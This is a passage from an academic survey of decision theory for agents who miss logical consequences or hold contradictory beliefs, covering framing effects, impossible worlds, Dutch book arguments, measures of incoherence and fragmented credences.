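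Giving people both survival and mortality figures partly supplies the sentence. In the experiment in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both sets of figures, or only survival figures, were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only mortality figures. The systematic review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* lists a similar result for a choice between a toxic, effective treatment and a milder, less effective one. We would expect this if the people who saw only mortality figures had failed to convert them into survival figures, but also if mortality figures are frightening when they appear alone.

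Researchers also disagree about whether a coherent reversal is rational. Tversky and Kahneman hold that people should choose the same way under two descriptions they would see as equivalent on reflection, even if they never reflect. Blume and colleagues take no position on this. A patient's choice can fit the patient's own theory and still be a mistake, because the sentence missing from that theory is true.

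A more general worry is that a modeller could rationalise almost anything by choosing a suitable theory. Removing sentences from AX adds atoms at which the two lists must match, so cancellation applies to fewer pairs of lists and is easier to satisfy. The modeller can therefore excuse any difference between two wordings by deleting the sentence that links them. If the modeller also allows nonstandard truth assignments, in which a test and its negation can both be true, they can excuse even differences between logically equivalent wordings.

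Still, removing statements from AX cannot make the model fit someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, or whose preference for throwing away a floating egg depends on what they plan to do with one that sinks. Blume and colleagues are right that observed choices can refute their model. But testing its explanation of framing would require establishing what is in AX before looking at the choices, for instance by asking people which descriptions they had converted into which.

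### Choices that describe their own effects

In constructive decision theory, "perform surgery" is a label, and the representation can attach any consequences to it. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, instead describe effects in the same language as tests. Their primitive choices have the form do(φ), meaning "make φ true". In their example, a policymaker considers raising the minimum wage to $15. This description doesn't determine an act, because it doesn't settle whether businesses will close as a result.

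Bjorndahl and Halpern fill the gap with a *selection function*, which Robert Stalnaker introduced to interpret sentences about what would have happened. For each starting state, it picks the closest state in which φ is true. They derive closeness from preferences too. If a policymaker is indifferent between "raise the wage, with or without closures" and "raise the wage without closures", then the state without closures counts as at least as close as the state with them. Two policymakers with the same probabilities and utilities may therefore disagree about the policy because they fill in its description differently.

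The theorem adds three axioms to cancellation. The first is that making something true when it is already true changes nothing, and the second is that closeness is transitive. The third, which is more demanding, is that the agent, given a full description of the circumstances, must treat a vague choice as equivalent to one of its precise versions. A policymaker who thinks closures are a toss-up, even given everything the language can express, will usually violate this axiom. The modeller would have to add a test that settles the matter, which is Savage's remedy of splitting the states again. The theorem also needs preferences over choices that nobody is ever offered, such as "bring about one of these two complete descriptions of the world".

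In *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023) extend the model to plans with several steps, such as walking to a café and then calling a friend if it is open. An atom that describes the start of a plan may not settle a test the agent makes later, because the first step may have changed the answer. They therefore assign a branching plan to each atom, and prove the representation theorem from a version of cancellation for such plans. The axiom requires the agent to treat logically equivalent formulas alike, so framing effects can arise only from separate primitive sentences, like "90 live" and "10 die", that logic alone does not connect.

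In *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*, Piermont and Pivato (2024) interpret vague descriptions without using closeness or probability. Their agent judges a description by the worst outcome that fits it, as a lawyer might read a clause in a contract with an untrustworthy partner. Two axioms are enough to derive the set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them: a more specific description is never worse, and if each of two descriptions is better than a third, then so is "one or the other". The first axiom would be wrong for someone who expects to choose the details, since they would want to keep their options open.

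### Agents who speak different languages

Since the states come from each agent's own language, two agents may have no states in common. Blume and colleagues imagine one investor who values Google by its price/earnings ratio and another who uses astrology. They can trade shares without understanding each other's tests.

Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, study what such agents can tell each other. They define a language as a set of sentences together with those the speaker believes, so it serves as both the tests and AX. In their example, one agent describes the price of oil in steps of $10 and the other in steps of 100 yuan, with 100 yuan set equal to $15. "Between 400 and 600 yuan" translates exactly as "between $60 and $90". "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means between $75 and $105, which the dollar speaker cannot express. The closest statement that implies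 it is "between $80 and $100", and the closest statement it implies is "between $70 and $110". If the dollar speaker assigns these two statements probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the yuan speaker's statement has a probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. An agent with precise probabilities in its own language can therefore have imprecise ones for what someone else says.

Some statements have no upper translation. Suppose the dollar speaker assumes that prices are never negative, while the yuan speaker knows that they were briefly negative early in the Covid pandemic. No sentence in the dollar speaker's language is broad enough to cover "below 200 yuan", because none covers negative prices.

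Guerdjikova and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on the languages, a translation satisfying three consistency requirements exists exactly when both languages can be read as partial descriptions of a single set of states. It may be that neither speaker could fully describe this set. Guerdjikova and colleagues assume that each speaker is logically omniscient within their own language.

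## Modelling an agent that misses logical consequences

Lipman's box holds $200, but a person who hasn't computed the 10,000th digit of √2 may prefer a sure $190, and so lose $10. To describe this choice as maximising expected utility, a modeller can add an impossible state in which the digit is 1 and the box is empty. If the agent gives this state a probability of q and cares only about the average payoff, the box is worth

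(1 − q) · $200 + q · $0 = $200(1 − q).

A q of 1/10 gives the earlier figure of $180, and a q of 0 gives the ideal agent's $200.

Hintikka (1989) introduced the idea of such states, calling them "impossible possible worlds", in an essay first published in 1975. Also in 1975, Veikko Rantala described urn models, which could serve as such states. Checking the sentence "every number has a larger one" is like drawing a number from an urn and then searching the urn for a larger one. Normally the urn's contents stay the same between draws, but in an urn model they can change, and an agent that thinks only a few draws ahead may not notice.

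### Why not add every inconsistent state?

The simplest plan would be to keep Savage's theory and put all the inconsistent states on the list. Lipman gives three reasons against it.

In the box problem, only one state is truly possible, so an act amounts to a single sum of money. But if the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits and thinks each could be any numeral, the model needs at least 100,000 states, and an act becomes a list of payoffs, one for each state. Savage's theory would require the agent to rank all such lists, which is a strange requirement for an agent who can't work everything out.

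Many of the states would also be hard to justify. Suppose the rule for the box is that it holds 200x dollars, where x is 1. To represent an agent who understands multiplication but hasn't realised that the box holds $200, the modeller needs a state in which 200 × 1 is not 200. Savage's theory doesn't specify which of these peculiar states to include.

Savage's axioms require an agent to have sensible preferences after learning that any event has occurred, even an impossible one. Lipman imagines an agent learning that envelope a holds $10 more than envelope b, b holds $10 more than envelope c, and c holds $10 more than a. Nobody would have sensible preferences among the envelopes after learning this.

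### Deriving the impossible states from preferences

Lipman therefore starts with only the possible states and acts defined on them. The agent hears a consistent set I of sentences, thinks about it in whatever way it likes, and then ranks the acts. The modeller needs to know this ranking for every such set. The impossible states come in only at the end, as part of the description of these rankings, just as probabilities and utilities do in Savage's theory.

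Two sets of sentences, I and J, are logically equivalent if they are true in the same possible states. The agent *recognises* the equivalence, written I ≈ J, if it also ranks the acts the same way after hearing either one. I is *at least as informative* as J, written I ≥ J, if I ≈ J or I ≈ I ∪ J, which means that adding J to I makes no difference to the agent.

Suppose an envelope contains a card numbered either 91 or 97. Since 91 is 7 × 13 and 97 is prime, "the number is 91" and "the number is composite" are equivalent here. The agent knows that exactly one of the numbers is composite but not which, and can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the card says 91. It values the ticket at $100 after hearing "91" and at $50 after hearing "composite", so it does not recognise the equivalence. Two impossible states are enough to represent this agent.

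| State | Sentences true in it | Ticket pays | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| possible | "91", "composite" | $100 | 1/4 |
| possible | "97", "prime" | $0 | 1/4 |
| impossible | "composite" | $0 | 1/4 |
| impossible | "prime" | $100 | 1/4 |

If the agent hears "91", only the top state remains, so the ticket is worth $100. If it hears "composite", the top state and the first impossible state remain, and the ticket's average value across them is $50.

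The first impossible state stands in for "97 is composite", but it doesn't contain the sentence "97". This is because an agent who has heard "97" ranks bets on the card the same way whether or not it also hears "prime", so by Lipman's definition "97" is at least as informative as "prime". Bets on the card can't show that the agent doesn't know 97 is prime.

Lipman calls preferences *consistent*, in a sense special to this theory, if they meet two conditions:

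- ≥ is transitive, so that I ≥ J and J ≥ K together imply I ≥ K.
- I ≥ J holds exactly when I ≥ {φ} holds for every sentence φ in J.

Theorem 2 states that preferences are consistent if and only if one can add impossible states so that two sets of sentences are true in the same states exactly when the agent recognises them as equivalent. For Theorem 3, suppose that the preferences are consistent, that a utility function can represent the agent's ranking of acts after it hears each set of sentences, and that one of two side conditions holds, the milder being that the language contains at least one contradiction. Then the agent can be modelled as conditionalising on what it hears and maximising expected utility over the enlarged set of states. Conversely, any agent that can be modelled this way has consistent preferences.

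The theory can help explain contracts. A contract may insure someone perfectly in every possible state and still look risky to them, because what they expect to receive varies across the impossible states. Lipman suggests that such people may prefer simpler or incomplete contracts.

### Agents that the theory leaves out

Transitivity excludes some agents that have a fixed amount of time to think. Suppose an agent has time for one step of a proof and always starts from the axioms if it has them. From the axioms it derives a lemma. Giving it the lemma too changes nothing, because it still spends its one step deriving the lemma, so the axioms are at least as informative as the lemma. From the lemma alone it derives a theorem, so the lemma is at least as informative as the theorem. But it can't get from the axioms to the theorem in one step, so transitivity fails. No set of states can represent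 this agent, because if the lemma is true in every state where the axioms are, and the theorem is true in every state where the lemma is, then the theorem is true in every state where the axioms are.

This problem depends on how the agent uses its time, although Lipman presents it as a problem for fixed budgets in general. Another agent might accept the lemma and spend its one step on the theorem, so it would make different choices after hearing "axioms and lemma" than after hearing only "axioms". The axioms would then not count as at least as informative as the lemma, so this chain would not violate transitivity.

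Lipman's other condition, consistency, excludes people who don't combine what they know, the kind of ignorance Hacking described. If someone has already heard two sentences but seeing them together would change their choices, their preferences are not consistent in Lipman's sense.

Even for the agents it covers, the theory does little to determine how strongly they believe anything. Lipman puts no restriction on what an act yields in an impossible state, so the theory doesn't fix that state's probability either. If the box otherwise holds $200, a 1/10 chance that it is empty makes it worth $180, but so does a 1/2 chance that it holds $160. One version of Lipman's proof gives every state the same probability.

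Extra states can also account for faults unrelated to logic. An agent may recognise every logical equivalence and still violate the sure-thing principle, yet Lipman shows that, under mild conditions, even this agent maximises expected utility over an enlarged set of states. The evidence that an agent misses logical consequences is therefore that its choices change when it hears the same information in an equivalent form, not that a model of it needs extra states.

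The box doesn't quite fit the theory, because with only one possible state, the box is still the same act as a sure $200. If the theory represents the agent as preferring $190 to the box, it must also represent the agent as preferring $190 to a sure $200. Lipman suggests defining acts on sentences instead of states.

### Bets on sentences

In *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020) model an agent that bets directly on sentences. Each bet pays a given sum if any sentence on its list is true. The agent perceives that φ implies ψ if adding φ to a list that already contains ψ never makes the bet more valuable to it. In the card example, someone who would pay extra to add "the number is 97" to a bet on "the number is prime" doesn't see that 97 is prime, which bets on the card alone could not reveal.

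Their main theorem requires only that the agent's ranking of bets be transitive. The ranking may be incomplete. Some set of states, with some sentences true in each, then reproduces exactly the implications the agent perceives. Several sets may do this, but there is always a largest one, and there is also a smallest if the agent distinguishes only finitely many kinds of bet.

The method can help distinguish two explanations of Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment. They described a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda, and 85% of people ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". People may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, or they may have read "and" as "or". To test this, an experimenter can start with a bet on "bank teller and feminist" and offer to add "bank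 teller" as another way to win. People who read "and" as "or" would pay nothing for the addition, while people who took "bank teller" to exclude feminists would pay something.

Such a mistake can lead someone to choose an act that is worse whatever happens. Suppose act f pays 4 if Linda is a bank teller and 2 if she isn't. Act g pays 3 if "bank teller" or "bank teller and feminist" is true, and 1 if she isn't a bank teller. In every possible state, f pays 1 more than g. But an agent may also consider an impossible state in which "bank teller and feminist" is true and "bank teller" is false. In that state f pays 2, while by its description g pays both 3 and 1. If the agent takes g to pay 3 there and gives the state a probability above one half, g looks better. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin model a cautious agent, who prefers one act to another only if every reading of the first is better than every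 reading of the second.

People miss implications even when the reasoning is short and money is at stake. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin describe a voting experiment adapted from Esponda and Vespa (2014). A colour is red or blue with equal probability. Each participant sees a signal that is right two-thirds of the time, then votes alongside two computers that know the colour. If the colour is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with probability two-thirds. The participant wins $20 if the majority is right.

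A participant's vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the colour is blue, so the participant should always vote blue. Even after 40 rounds, 80% of participants did not do this. If the computers' votes are independent, always voting blue earns an average of $18.89 a round, compared with $17.41 for following the signal. The participants knew all the rules. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin represent them with states in which the colour is red and the participant's vote still decides the outcome.

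### Four models of limited knowledge

Logicians usually start from what an agent knows instead of what it chooses. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four ways of modelling an agent that knows some sentences but not all their consequences.

| Approach | The agent knows φ if | The modeller must supply |
|---|---|---|
| syntactic | φ is on a list | the list |
| awareness | φ is true in every state the agent considers possible, and the agent is aware of φ | the states and the sentences the agent is aware of |
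| algorithmic knowledge | the agent's algorithm answers "yes" to φ | the algorithm |
| impossible worlds | φ is true in every state the agent considers possible, including any impossible ones | the states and what is true in each impossible one |

Without probabilities, the approaches are equally expressive. For any finite list of sentences, one can build a model of each kind in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. In the impossible-worlds approach, a single impossible state that contains just those sentences is enough. In the awareness approach, the agent is aware of just those sentences and considers no states possible. Every sentence then counts as true in all the states it considers possible, so the agent knows whatever it is aware of. Because the models are so flexible, no law about knowledge holds in all of them, and we cannot predict from the approaches alone what an agent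 will know.

The awareness trick fails if the agent must consider at least one state possible, because the sentences it knows are then all true in a possible state and so must be jointly consistent. An awareness model therefore cannot represent an agent that accepts both p and not-p, but an impossible-worlds model can if every state the agent considers possible is inconsistent.

A model that uses probabilities needs at least one state to assign them to. In an awareness model, probabilities obey the usual laws, so logically equivalent sentences have the same probability. The sentence "the box is empty" therefore has a probability of zero, whether or not the agent is aware of it. An awareness model can't assign it the bettor's probability of 1/10, but an impossible-worlds model can.

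Halpern and Pucella also show that the model barely constrains an agent's probabilities. The probabilities of the states must still add up to 1, but in general a single sentence can have any probability from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.1 to a state where a digit is both odd and not odd, and divides the rest equally between "odd" and "not odd". Each sentence then has a probability of 0.55, so the agent would pay up to $55 for a ticket that returns $100 if the digit is odd, and up to $55 for one that returns $100 if it isn't. Together the tickets would cost $110 and return $100. In the box example, the modeller can prevent this by requiring that exactly one of "empty" and "not empty" is true in every state.

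Cozic (2006), in *Impossible States at Work*, extends this approach to choice. Models of choice inherit logical omniscience from the models of belief they contain, so Cozic replaces the belief model with a weaker one that allows impossible states. He also gives a complete set of axioms for probabilities over those states.

Elliott (2019), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, raises a difficulty for any model that uses both possible and impossible worlds. Under weak assumptions, most of the propositions that one can build from these worlds are inexpressible, yet the model gives the agent attitudes towards them. For example, suppose there is a state for every set of sentences. A language of ten sentences then has 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of states, but only ten of these sets correspond to the truth of a sentence. This seems more troubling if the model is meant to describe what is in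 a person's head than if it is only meant to predict bets on the ten sentences.

### Agents with some logic but not all of it

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the problem of logical omniscience as one of balancing idealisation against the logical abilities of the agents in the model. Most people have some logical ability but are not logically omniscient. They immediately reject "it is raining and it is not raining", but they can't tell whether a long formula is contradictory.

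In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring proves that complete states can't represent such people. He calls a set of sentences *blatantly* inconsistent if one can derive a contradiction from it by applying at most one rule of inference once. Any other inconsistent set is *subtly* inconsistent. For example, {A, if A then B, not-B} is blatantly inconsistent. The set {A, B, if A then (if B then C), not-C} is subtly inconsistent, because deriving the contradiction takes two steps.

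A moderately competent reasoner should rule out every blatantly inconsistent state but might accept a subtly inconsistent one. Bjerring showed that no complete state is subtly inconsistent. For example, any complete state that extends the four-sentence set above must contain either "if B then C" or its negation. "If B then C" contradicts B and not-C in one step, and its negation contradicts A and "if A then (if B then C)" in one step.

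The general proof uses two conditions that together make a set of sentences consistent. For each sentence, the set must contain either that sentence or its negation, but not both, and it must contain "if X then Y" exactly when it lacks X or contains Y. An inconsistent complete state violates at least one of these conditions, and Bjerring checks that every violation yields a contradiction within one step. This step may use a rule he adds for convenience, which derives both A and not-B from "not (if A then B)", but he argues that the result doesn't depend on the details of the rules. The result holds even when a theorem's proof is long, because a complete state must accept or reject every line. If it accepts the axioms and rejects the theorem, it must reject some line while accepting the premises from which that line follows.

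A modeller who uses complete states thus seems to have two bad options. If the modeller removes the blatantly inconsistent states, no impossible states remain and the agent is logically omniscient. If the modeller keeps them all, the agent may fail to draw even the simplest conclusion.

Bjerring thinks the most promising solution is to use incomplete states, such as the two impossible states in the card example. But it is hard to say how incomplete they can be. Any competent reasoner, it seems, would reject a state where "A and B" is true but A has no truth value.

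A modeller can also use a smaller language. Halpern and Pucella treat "n is prime" as a single sentence with no internal structure, and leave the details of multiplication out of each state. A state in which 91 is prime then contains none of the steps that would show it isn't. This works for an agent that bets only on the final answer, but would fail if the agent could also bet on whether 7 × 13 is 91.

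Another reply is that a contradiction can be easy to check but hard to find. Halpern and Pucella remark that people often accept an impossible state because they haven't looked at it carefully. A complete state in which the box is empty settles every line of the calculation of √2 to 10,000 digits, and the mistake may be in any of them. Anyone could confirm the mistake if someone pointed it out, but finding it could take as long as the calculation itself. Bjerring's definition still counts this state as blatantly inconsistent. For predicting choices, the time the agent would need to find the contradiction seems more useful than the number of steps needed to derive it.

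A further difficulty, which does not depend on states, is that if an agent's knowledge always includes whatever follows from it in one step, it includes everything that follows in any number of steps. Rasmussen concludes that we can't expect a limited agent's knowledge to be closed under any rule except the trivial one that takes A to A, although we can still expect the agent to make simple inferences. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, respond by modelling the steps of reasoning themselves, so that the agent's beliefs can change as it thinks.

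### Matching the model to the failure

Halpern and Pucella recommend choosing a model based on why the agent misses logical consequences. An awareness model suits an agent that lacks a concept. The modeller lists the basic sentences the agent has never considered and treats the agent as unaware of every sentence that contains one of them. This describes the agent from outside, since the agent's own picture of the problem doesn't include these sentences.

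For an agent that has the concepts but can't do the computation, the best choice of model depends on how much the modeller knows about the agent's methods. Security researchers often assume an eavesdropper that can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys it already has, but can't break a code in any other way. These rules amount to an algorithm, so the algorithmic approach identifies exactly which messages the eavesdropper can read. If the sender has no idea what method the eavesdropper uses, an awareness model is more convenient, because the sender can assign probabilities to the states in which the eavesdropper has read the message and those in which it hasn't.

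Impossible states are suited to modelling an agent that treats a logical question as open and is willing to bet on the answer, as with the box. Halpern and Pucella suggest choosing the states by starting from the agent's own rough description of the problem and discarding only those that fail some simple test. An agent that wonders which of k numbers are prime starts with 2ᵏ states, only one of which is possible. A simple test would reject the states in which 3 is composite, but not those in which 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is composite. An agent with more time can apply a stricter test.

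When choices are the only evidence, the modeller can use Lipman's method if they can vary what the agent hears, and Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's method if the agent will bet on sentences. The syntactic approach is mainly useful for recording what someone is already known to believe, because a list of believed sentences gives no basis for predicting which sentences will be on it.

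## Choosing with beliefs that contradict one another

An agent may hold beliefs that contradict each other, often because it acquired them at different times and never compared them. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, adapts an example from David Lewis about a man called Magellan, who believes that Apple Street runs north–south, that Banana Street runs east–west, and that the two streets are parallel. He has never had all three beliefs in mind at once, so he hasn't noticed that they conflict.

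### Reasoning from a contradiction

Magellan's beliefs imply both that Apple Street runs north–south and that it doesn't. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so his beliefs can justify any act. If Apple Street runs north–south, then "Apple Street runs north–south or Magellan should sell his house" is true. But his beliefs also imply that Apple Street doesn't run north–south, so it follows that he should sell his house. The same steps can prove that he should keep it.

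Nobody sells a house because their beliefs about streets are contradictory. In 1970, Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor suggested reasoning from the *maximal consistent subsets* of a theory, which are consistent sets of its sentences that would become inconsistent if one added any other sentence of the theory. Magellan's theory has three such subsets.

| Beliefs kept | Direction of Apple Street |
|---|---|
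| Apple runs north–south, Banana runs east–west | north–south |
| Apple runs north–south, the streets are parallel | north–south |
| Banana runs east–west, the streets are parallel | east–west |

A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows from each of the three subsets, and so accepts nothing about selling houses. The cook who dropped each belief about the egg carton in turn was using this method, which works well when the same act is best according to every subset. But suppose Magellan wants to go north and can either walk along Apple Street or pay for a taxi. Walking is best according to two of the subsets and useless according to the third.

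He could go with the majority of subsets, but the count depends on how he words his beliefs. If he stored his beliefs about the directions of the two streets as a single sentence joined by "and", there would be only two subsets. One would contain that sentence and the other only "the streets are parallel", which doesn't imply any direction for Apple Street. "East–west" would then have no majority, although he believes the same things as before.

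The other repair is to adopt a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. In Graham Priest's logic of paradox (1979), a sentence can be true, false or both, and an argument is valid if its conclusion is true or both whenever all its premises are. Suppose p is both true and false, and r is only false. Then "p or r" and "not-p" are each both true and false, so r does not follow from them. This blocks the argument for selling the house.

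Magellan can now keep all his beliefs, but he loses a useful form of argument. Someone who knows that the keys are in the car or the kitchen, and that they aren't in the car, can no longer conclude that they are in the kitchen. The logic also doesn't settle whether Magellan should walk. To calculate the expected utility of walking, a modeller would have to decide what happens to someone who walks north along a street that both does and doesn't run north–south. The same difficulty arises with impossible states.

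Neither repair accounts for how strongly Magellan holds each belief. He may be almost certain about Banana Street and have only a vague impression that the streets are parallel. Degrees of belief, which philosophers call *credences*, can represent this difference, but they can conflict too.

### The sure-loss argument

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. If it will pay up to $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, and the same for a ticket on not-A, it will pay $1.20 for the two. Exactly one of them pays, so the agent loses $0.20 whatever happens. An agent with a credence of 0.4 in each would sell both tickets for a total of $0.80 and then have to pay out $1. In general, an agent that bets this way with credences of x in A and y in not-A can be made to lose |x + y − 1| on each pair of $1 tickets.

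A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* entry traces the idea to a passing remark by Ramsey and notes a continuing debate about whether any version of the argument works. Bruno de Finetti called credences that allow a Dutch book *incoherent*.

Credences that obey the probability axioms never allow a sure loss from finitely many bets. Each bet at the agent's own prices has an expected gain of zero under those credences, so any finite set of them does too. A set that lost money in every state would have a negative expected gain. The conclusion of the argument is that an agent should obey the axioms.

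One objection is that nobody may ever offer these bets. The usual reply is that the agent has a fault even if no one exploits it, because it gives the same thing two different values. It can see that the two tickets together are worth exactly $1, but its separate prices for them add up to $1.20.

This reply assumes that a pair of tickets should cost the sum of their separate prices. Pruss's level set integral, a way of valuing bets, drops this assumption. Roughly, it adds up, over every amount of money, the agent's credence that the total payoff will exceed that amount. The agent values either ticket alone at $0.60 but the pair at $1, because it is certain that the pair pays $1. After it buys one ticket for $0.60, it will pay only $0.40 for the other, so it avoids the loss. But it has to keep track of every bet it already holds, which is demanding for an agent that can't keep its beliefs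 consistent.

Another objection is that the bookmaker needs the logic that the agent lacks in order to exploit the agent deliberately. Hacking makes this point about a bettor and a bookmaker who are equally ignorant of a theorem. The bookmaker might still offer the losing bets by accident, but agents with coherent credences also lose money by accident. A sure loss is special because logic alone is enough to predict it, and this makes no practical difference if neither side can do the logic. So the argument is strong against credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, but much weaker against a credence of 0.6 in a contradiction that takes a page to expose.

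### Measuring incoherence

No actual person's credences are perfectly coherent, so it would be useful to know how much incoherence matters. The size of the sure loss is a poor measure by itself, because doubling the stakes doubles it. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) divides the loss by the amount that either the buyer or the seller invests. Suppose a buyer has credence 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation, and pays $0.60 for a $1 ticket on each. If each side's investment is the most it could lose on each ticket, added together, the buyer invests $1.20 and the seller $0.80. The buyer's sure loss of $0.20 is then about 17% of the buyer's investment and 25% of the seller's. A third version divides the loss by the total face value of the tickets, which gives 10%.

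These rates don't reflect how widespread the incoherence is. A person with credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation has the same rate whether this happens with one claim or ten unrelated ones. Another approach measures the distance to the nearest coherent credences, which here are 0.5 and 0.5. The squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 for one claim and 0.2 for ten.

Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel proved that moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences always makes an agent's credences more accurate, under fairly general conditions on how one measures accuracy and distance. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the sentence's truth value, which is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Credences of 0.6 in both a sentence and its negation score 0.52 whichever is true, while credences of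 0.5 in both score 0.5. Staffel also argues that such a move reduces the agent's exposure to sure losses. People who can't become fully coherent therefore still have a reason to become less incoherent.

In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek shows that the same move can lead to worse choices. Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but he has a credence of 0.2 in both heads and tails. He can choose between two bets.

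| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff, given the known chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| risky | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

The risky bet is better whenever the probability of heads is below one third. If Joshua decides using his credence in heads, he correctly chooses the risky bet. If he uses his credence in tails, he treats heads as 80% likely and chooses the safe one. If he moves his credences halfway towards the nearest coherent ones, to 0.35 each for heads and tails, his Brier score improves from 0.68 to 0.545 however the coin lands, and his sure loss halves. But he then chooses the safe bet whichever credence he uses.

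Joshua should instead raise only his credence in tails, which conflicts with what he knows. Moving it to 0.5 reduces his sure loss by as much and gives him an expected Brier score of 0.41. This improvement isn't guaranteed, because his score would rise to 0.89 if the coin landed heads. A guaranteed improvement is therefore most useful to someone who has no idea which of their credences is wrong.

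Konek concludes that the size of a sure loss is a bad measure of how well credences guide action. He would instead measure how far the choices those credences recommend fall short of the best available, averaged over many decisions. He also shows that, for credences in a sentence and its negation, some move towards coherence is certain to both reduce this average shortfall and improve accuracy, as long as the two measures are similar enough.

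New evidence causes a further problem. Suppose two cooks each assign a probability of 0.5 to the egg sinking and 0.5 to it floating. Their other credences are as follows.

| | First cook | Second cook |
|---|---|---|
| sinks and good | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| sinks and rotten | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| floats and good | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| floats and rotten | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| total | 1.10 | 1.08 |

The second cook starts out less incoherent than the first. If the egg floats and both update by dividing by their credence of 0.5 in floating, the first cook has credences of 0.5 in "good" and 0.5 in "rotten", which are coherent, while the second has 0.54 in each. If it sinks, the first cook has 0.6 in each and is still more incoherent than the second. Babic gives a similar case in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* and objects that a comparison of two people's rationality shouldn't depend on luck like this.

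It is also unclear whether the cooks should divide by 0.5, because the first cook's credences in the two ways of sinking add up to 0.6, and dividing by that would give a different answer. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that conditionalisation isn't defined for incoherent credences. They extend one of the sure-loss arguments for conditionalisation to find a condition that any agent's plan for updating can meet.

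### Fragmented decision theory

Incoherent credences also make it hard to say what an agent's expected utilities are. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine someone who can press a piano key with "the second finger from the left", which is also "the fourth finger from the right". If pressing the key has a different expected utility under each description, the theory needs a reason to use one description rather than the other.

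Elga and Rayo instead give the agent several credence functions, each coherent. An *access table* lists the agent's *choice conditions*, the types of situation in which it may have to choose, and gives a credence function for each. Here is a table for Magellan with made-up credences.

| Choice condition | Credence that the streets are parallel |
|---|---|
| someone asks which way a street runs | 0.1 |
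| someone asks how the two streets lie relative to each other | 0.9 |

The agent should maximise expected utility using the credence function for the current condition. If the table has only one row, this is the standard theory.

The table also helps to model agents that recognise some logical consequences but not all. It seems irrational to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. So one might require an agent never to give a sentence higher credence than any of that sentence's obvious consequences. But with a single credence function, this requirement extends through chains of obvious steps to consequences that are not obvious, and the same problem arises for knowledge.

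With several credence functions, each obvious step can hold in a different row. Elga and Rayo require coherence only for the sentences the agent is attending to in that row, which they call *salient*, and for sentences built directly from them. If A and B are salient in condition c, and P_c is the credence function for that condition, then:

- P_c(not-A) = 1 − P_c(A)
- P_c(A or B) = P_c(A) + P_c(B) − P_c(A and B)
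- P_c(A and B) is no greater than P_c(A) or P_c(B).

This is *local coherence*. Elga and Rayo combine it with full coherence over possible states by including states in which words like "and" don't have their usual meaning. An agent who doubts a logical truth is then unsure whether a certain string of words is true.

In one of their examples, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S is "it is sunny" and W is "it is windy":

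((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The part before the main "and" is true exactly when S is. The rest is true exactly when W is true and S isn't. So the sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at a glance.

In the simplest version of the model, he treats every sentence he hasn't analysed as a separate coin toss. If only the whole sentence is salient, he gives it a credence of 0.5. The bet then has an expected gain of 0.5 × £100 − £5 = £45, so under the rule he should take it.

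Watson can also stop to think. Each time he attends to some parts of the sentence, he learns how the logical words combine them, and he conditionalises every row of his table on this. If he first attends to the two halves of the sentence, he learns that both must be true for the sentence to be true, so his credence in it falls to 0.25 and the expected gain to £20. Once he has analysed the smaller parts too, his credence is zero and he declines the bet. If he starts with the smallest parts instead, his credence stays at 0.5 until he puts the two halves together.

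Even local coherence can be too demanding. Elga and Rayo give an example, which they credit to Sinan Dogramaci, of a card player who assigns the right probabilities to drawing an ace (4/52), a heart (13/52) and the ace of hearts (1/52). Local coherence then requires the player to assign exactly 16/52 to drawing an ace or a heart, but many sensible people would get this wrong. Elga and Rayo accept that a realistic account of what is obvious would be messier.

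### Can the conditions fit any behaviour?

Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo*, objects that some pairing of credences with choice conditions will match whatever a person does. If Magellan gives conflicting directions, for example, a modeller can always accommodate them by adding another row to the table. The problem gets worse if the person's values can also differ between conditions, which Elga and Rayo allow.

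Norby argues that fragments explain nothing. Suppose we say that Magellan acts as if the streets are parallel whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. If "active" just means that the belief is guiding his behaviour, we have said only that he acts on the belief when he acts on it. Psychologists could find out when people recall particular beliefs. For example, someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it on seeing "Sal". But Norby thinks that once we know such facts, we no longer need the fragments.

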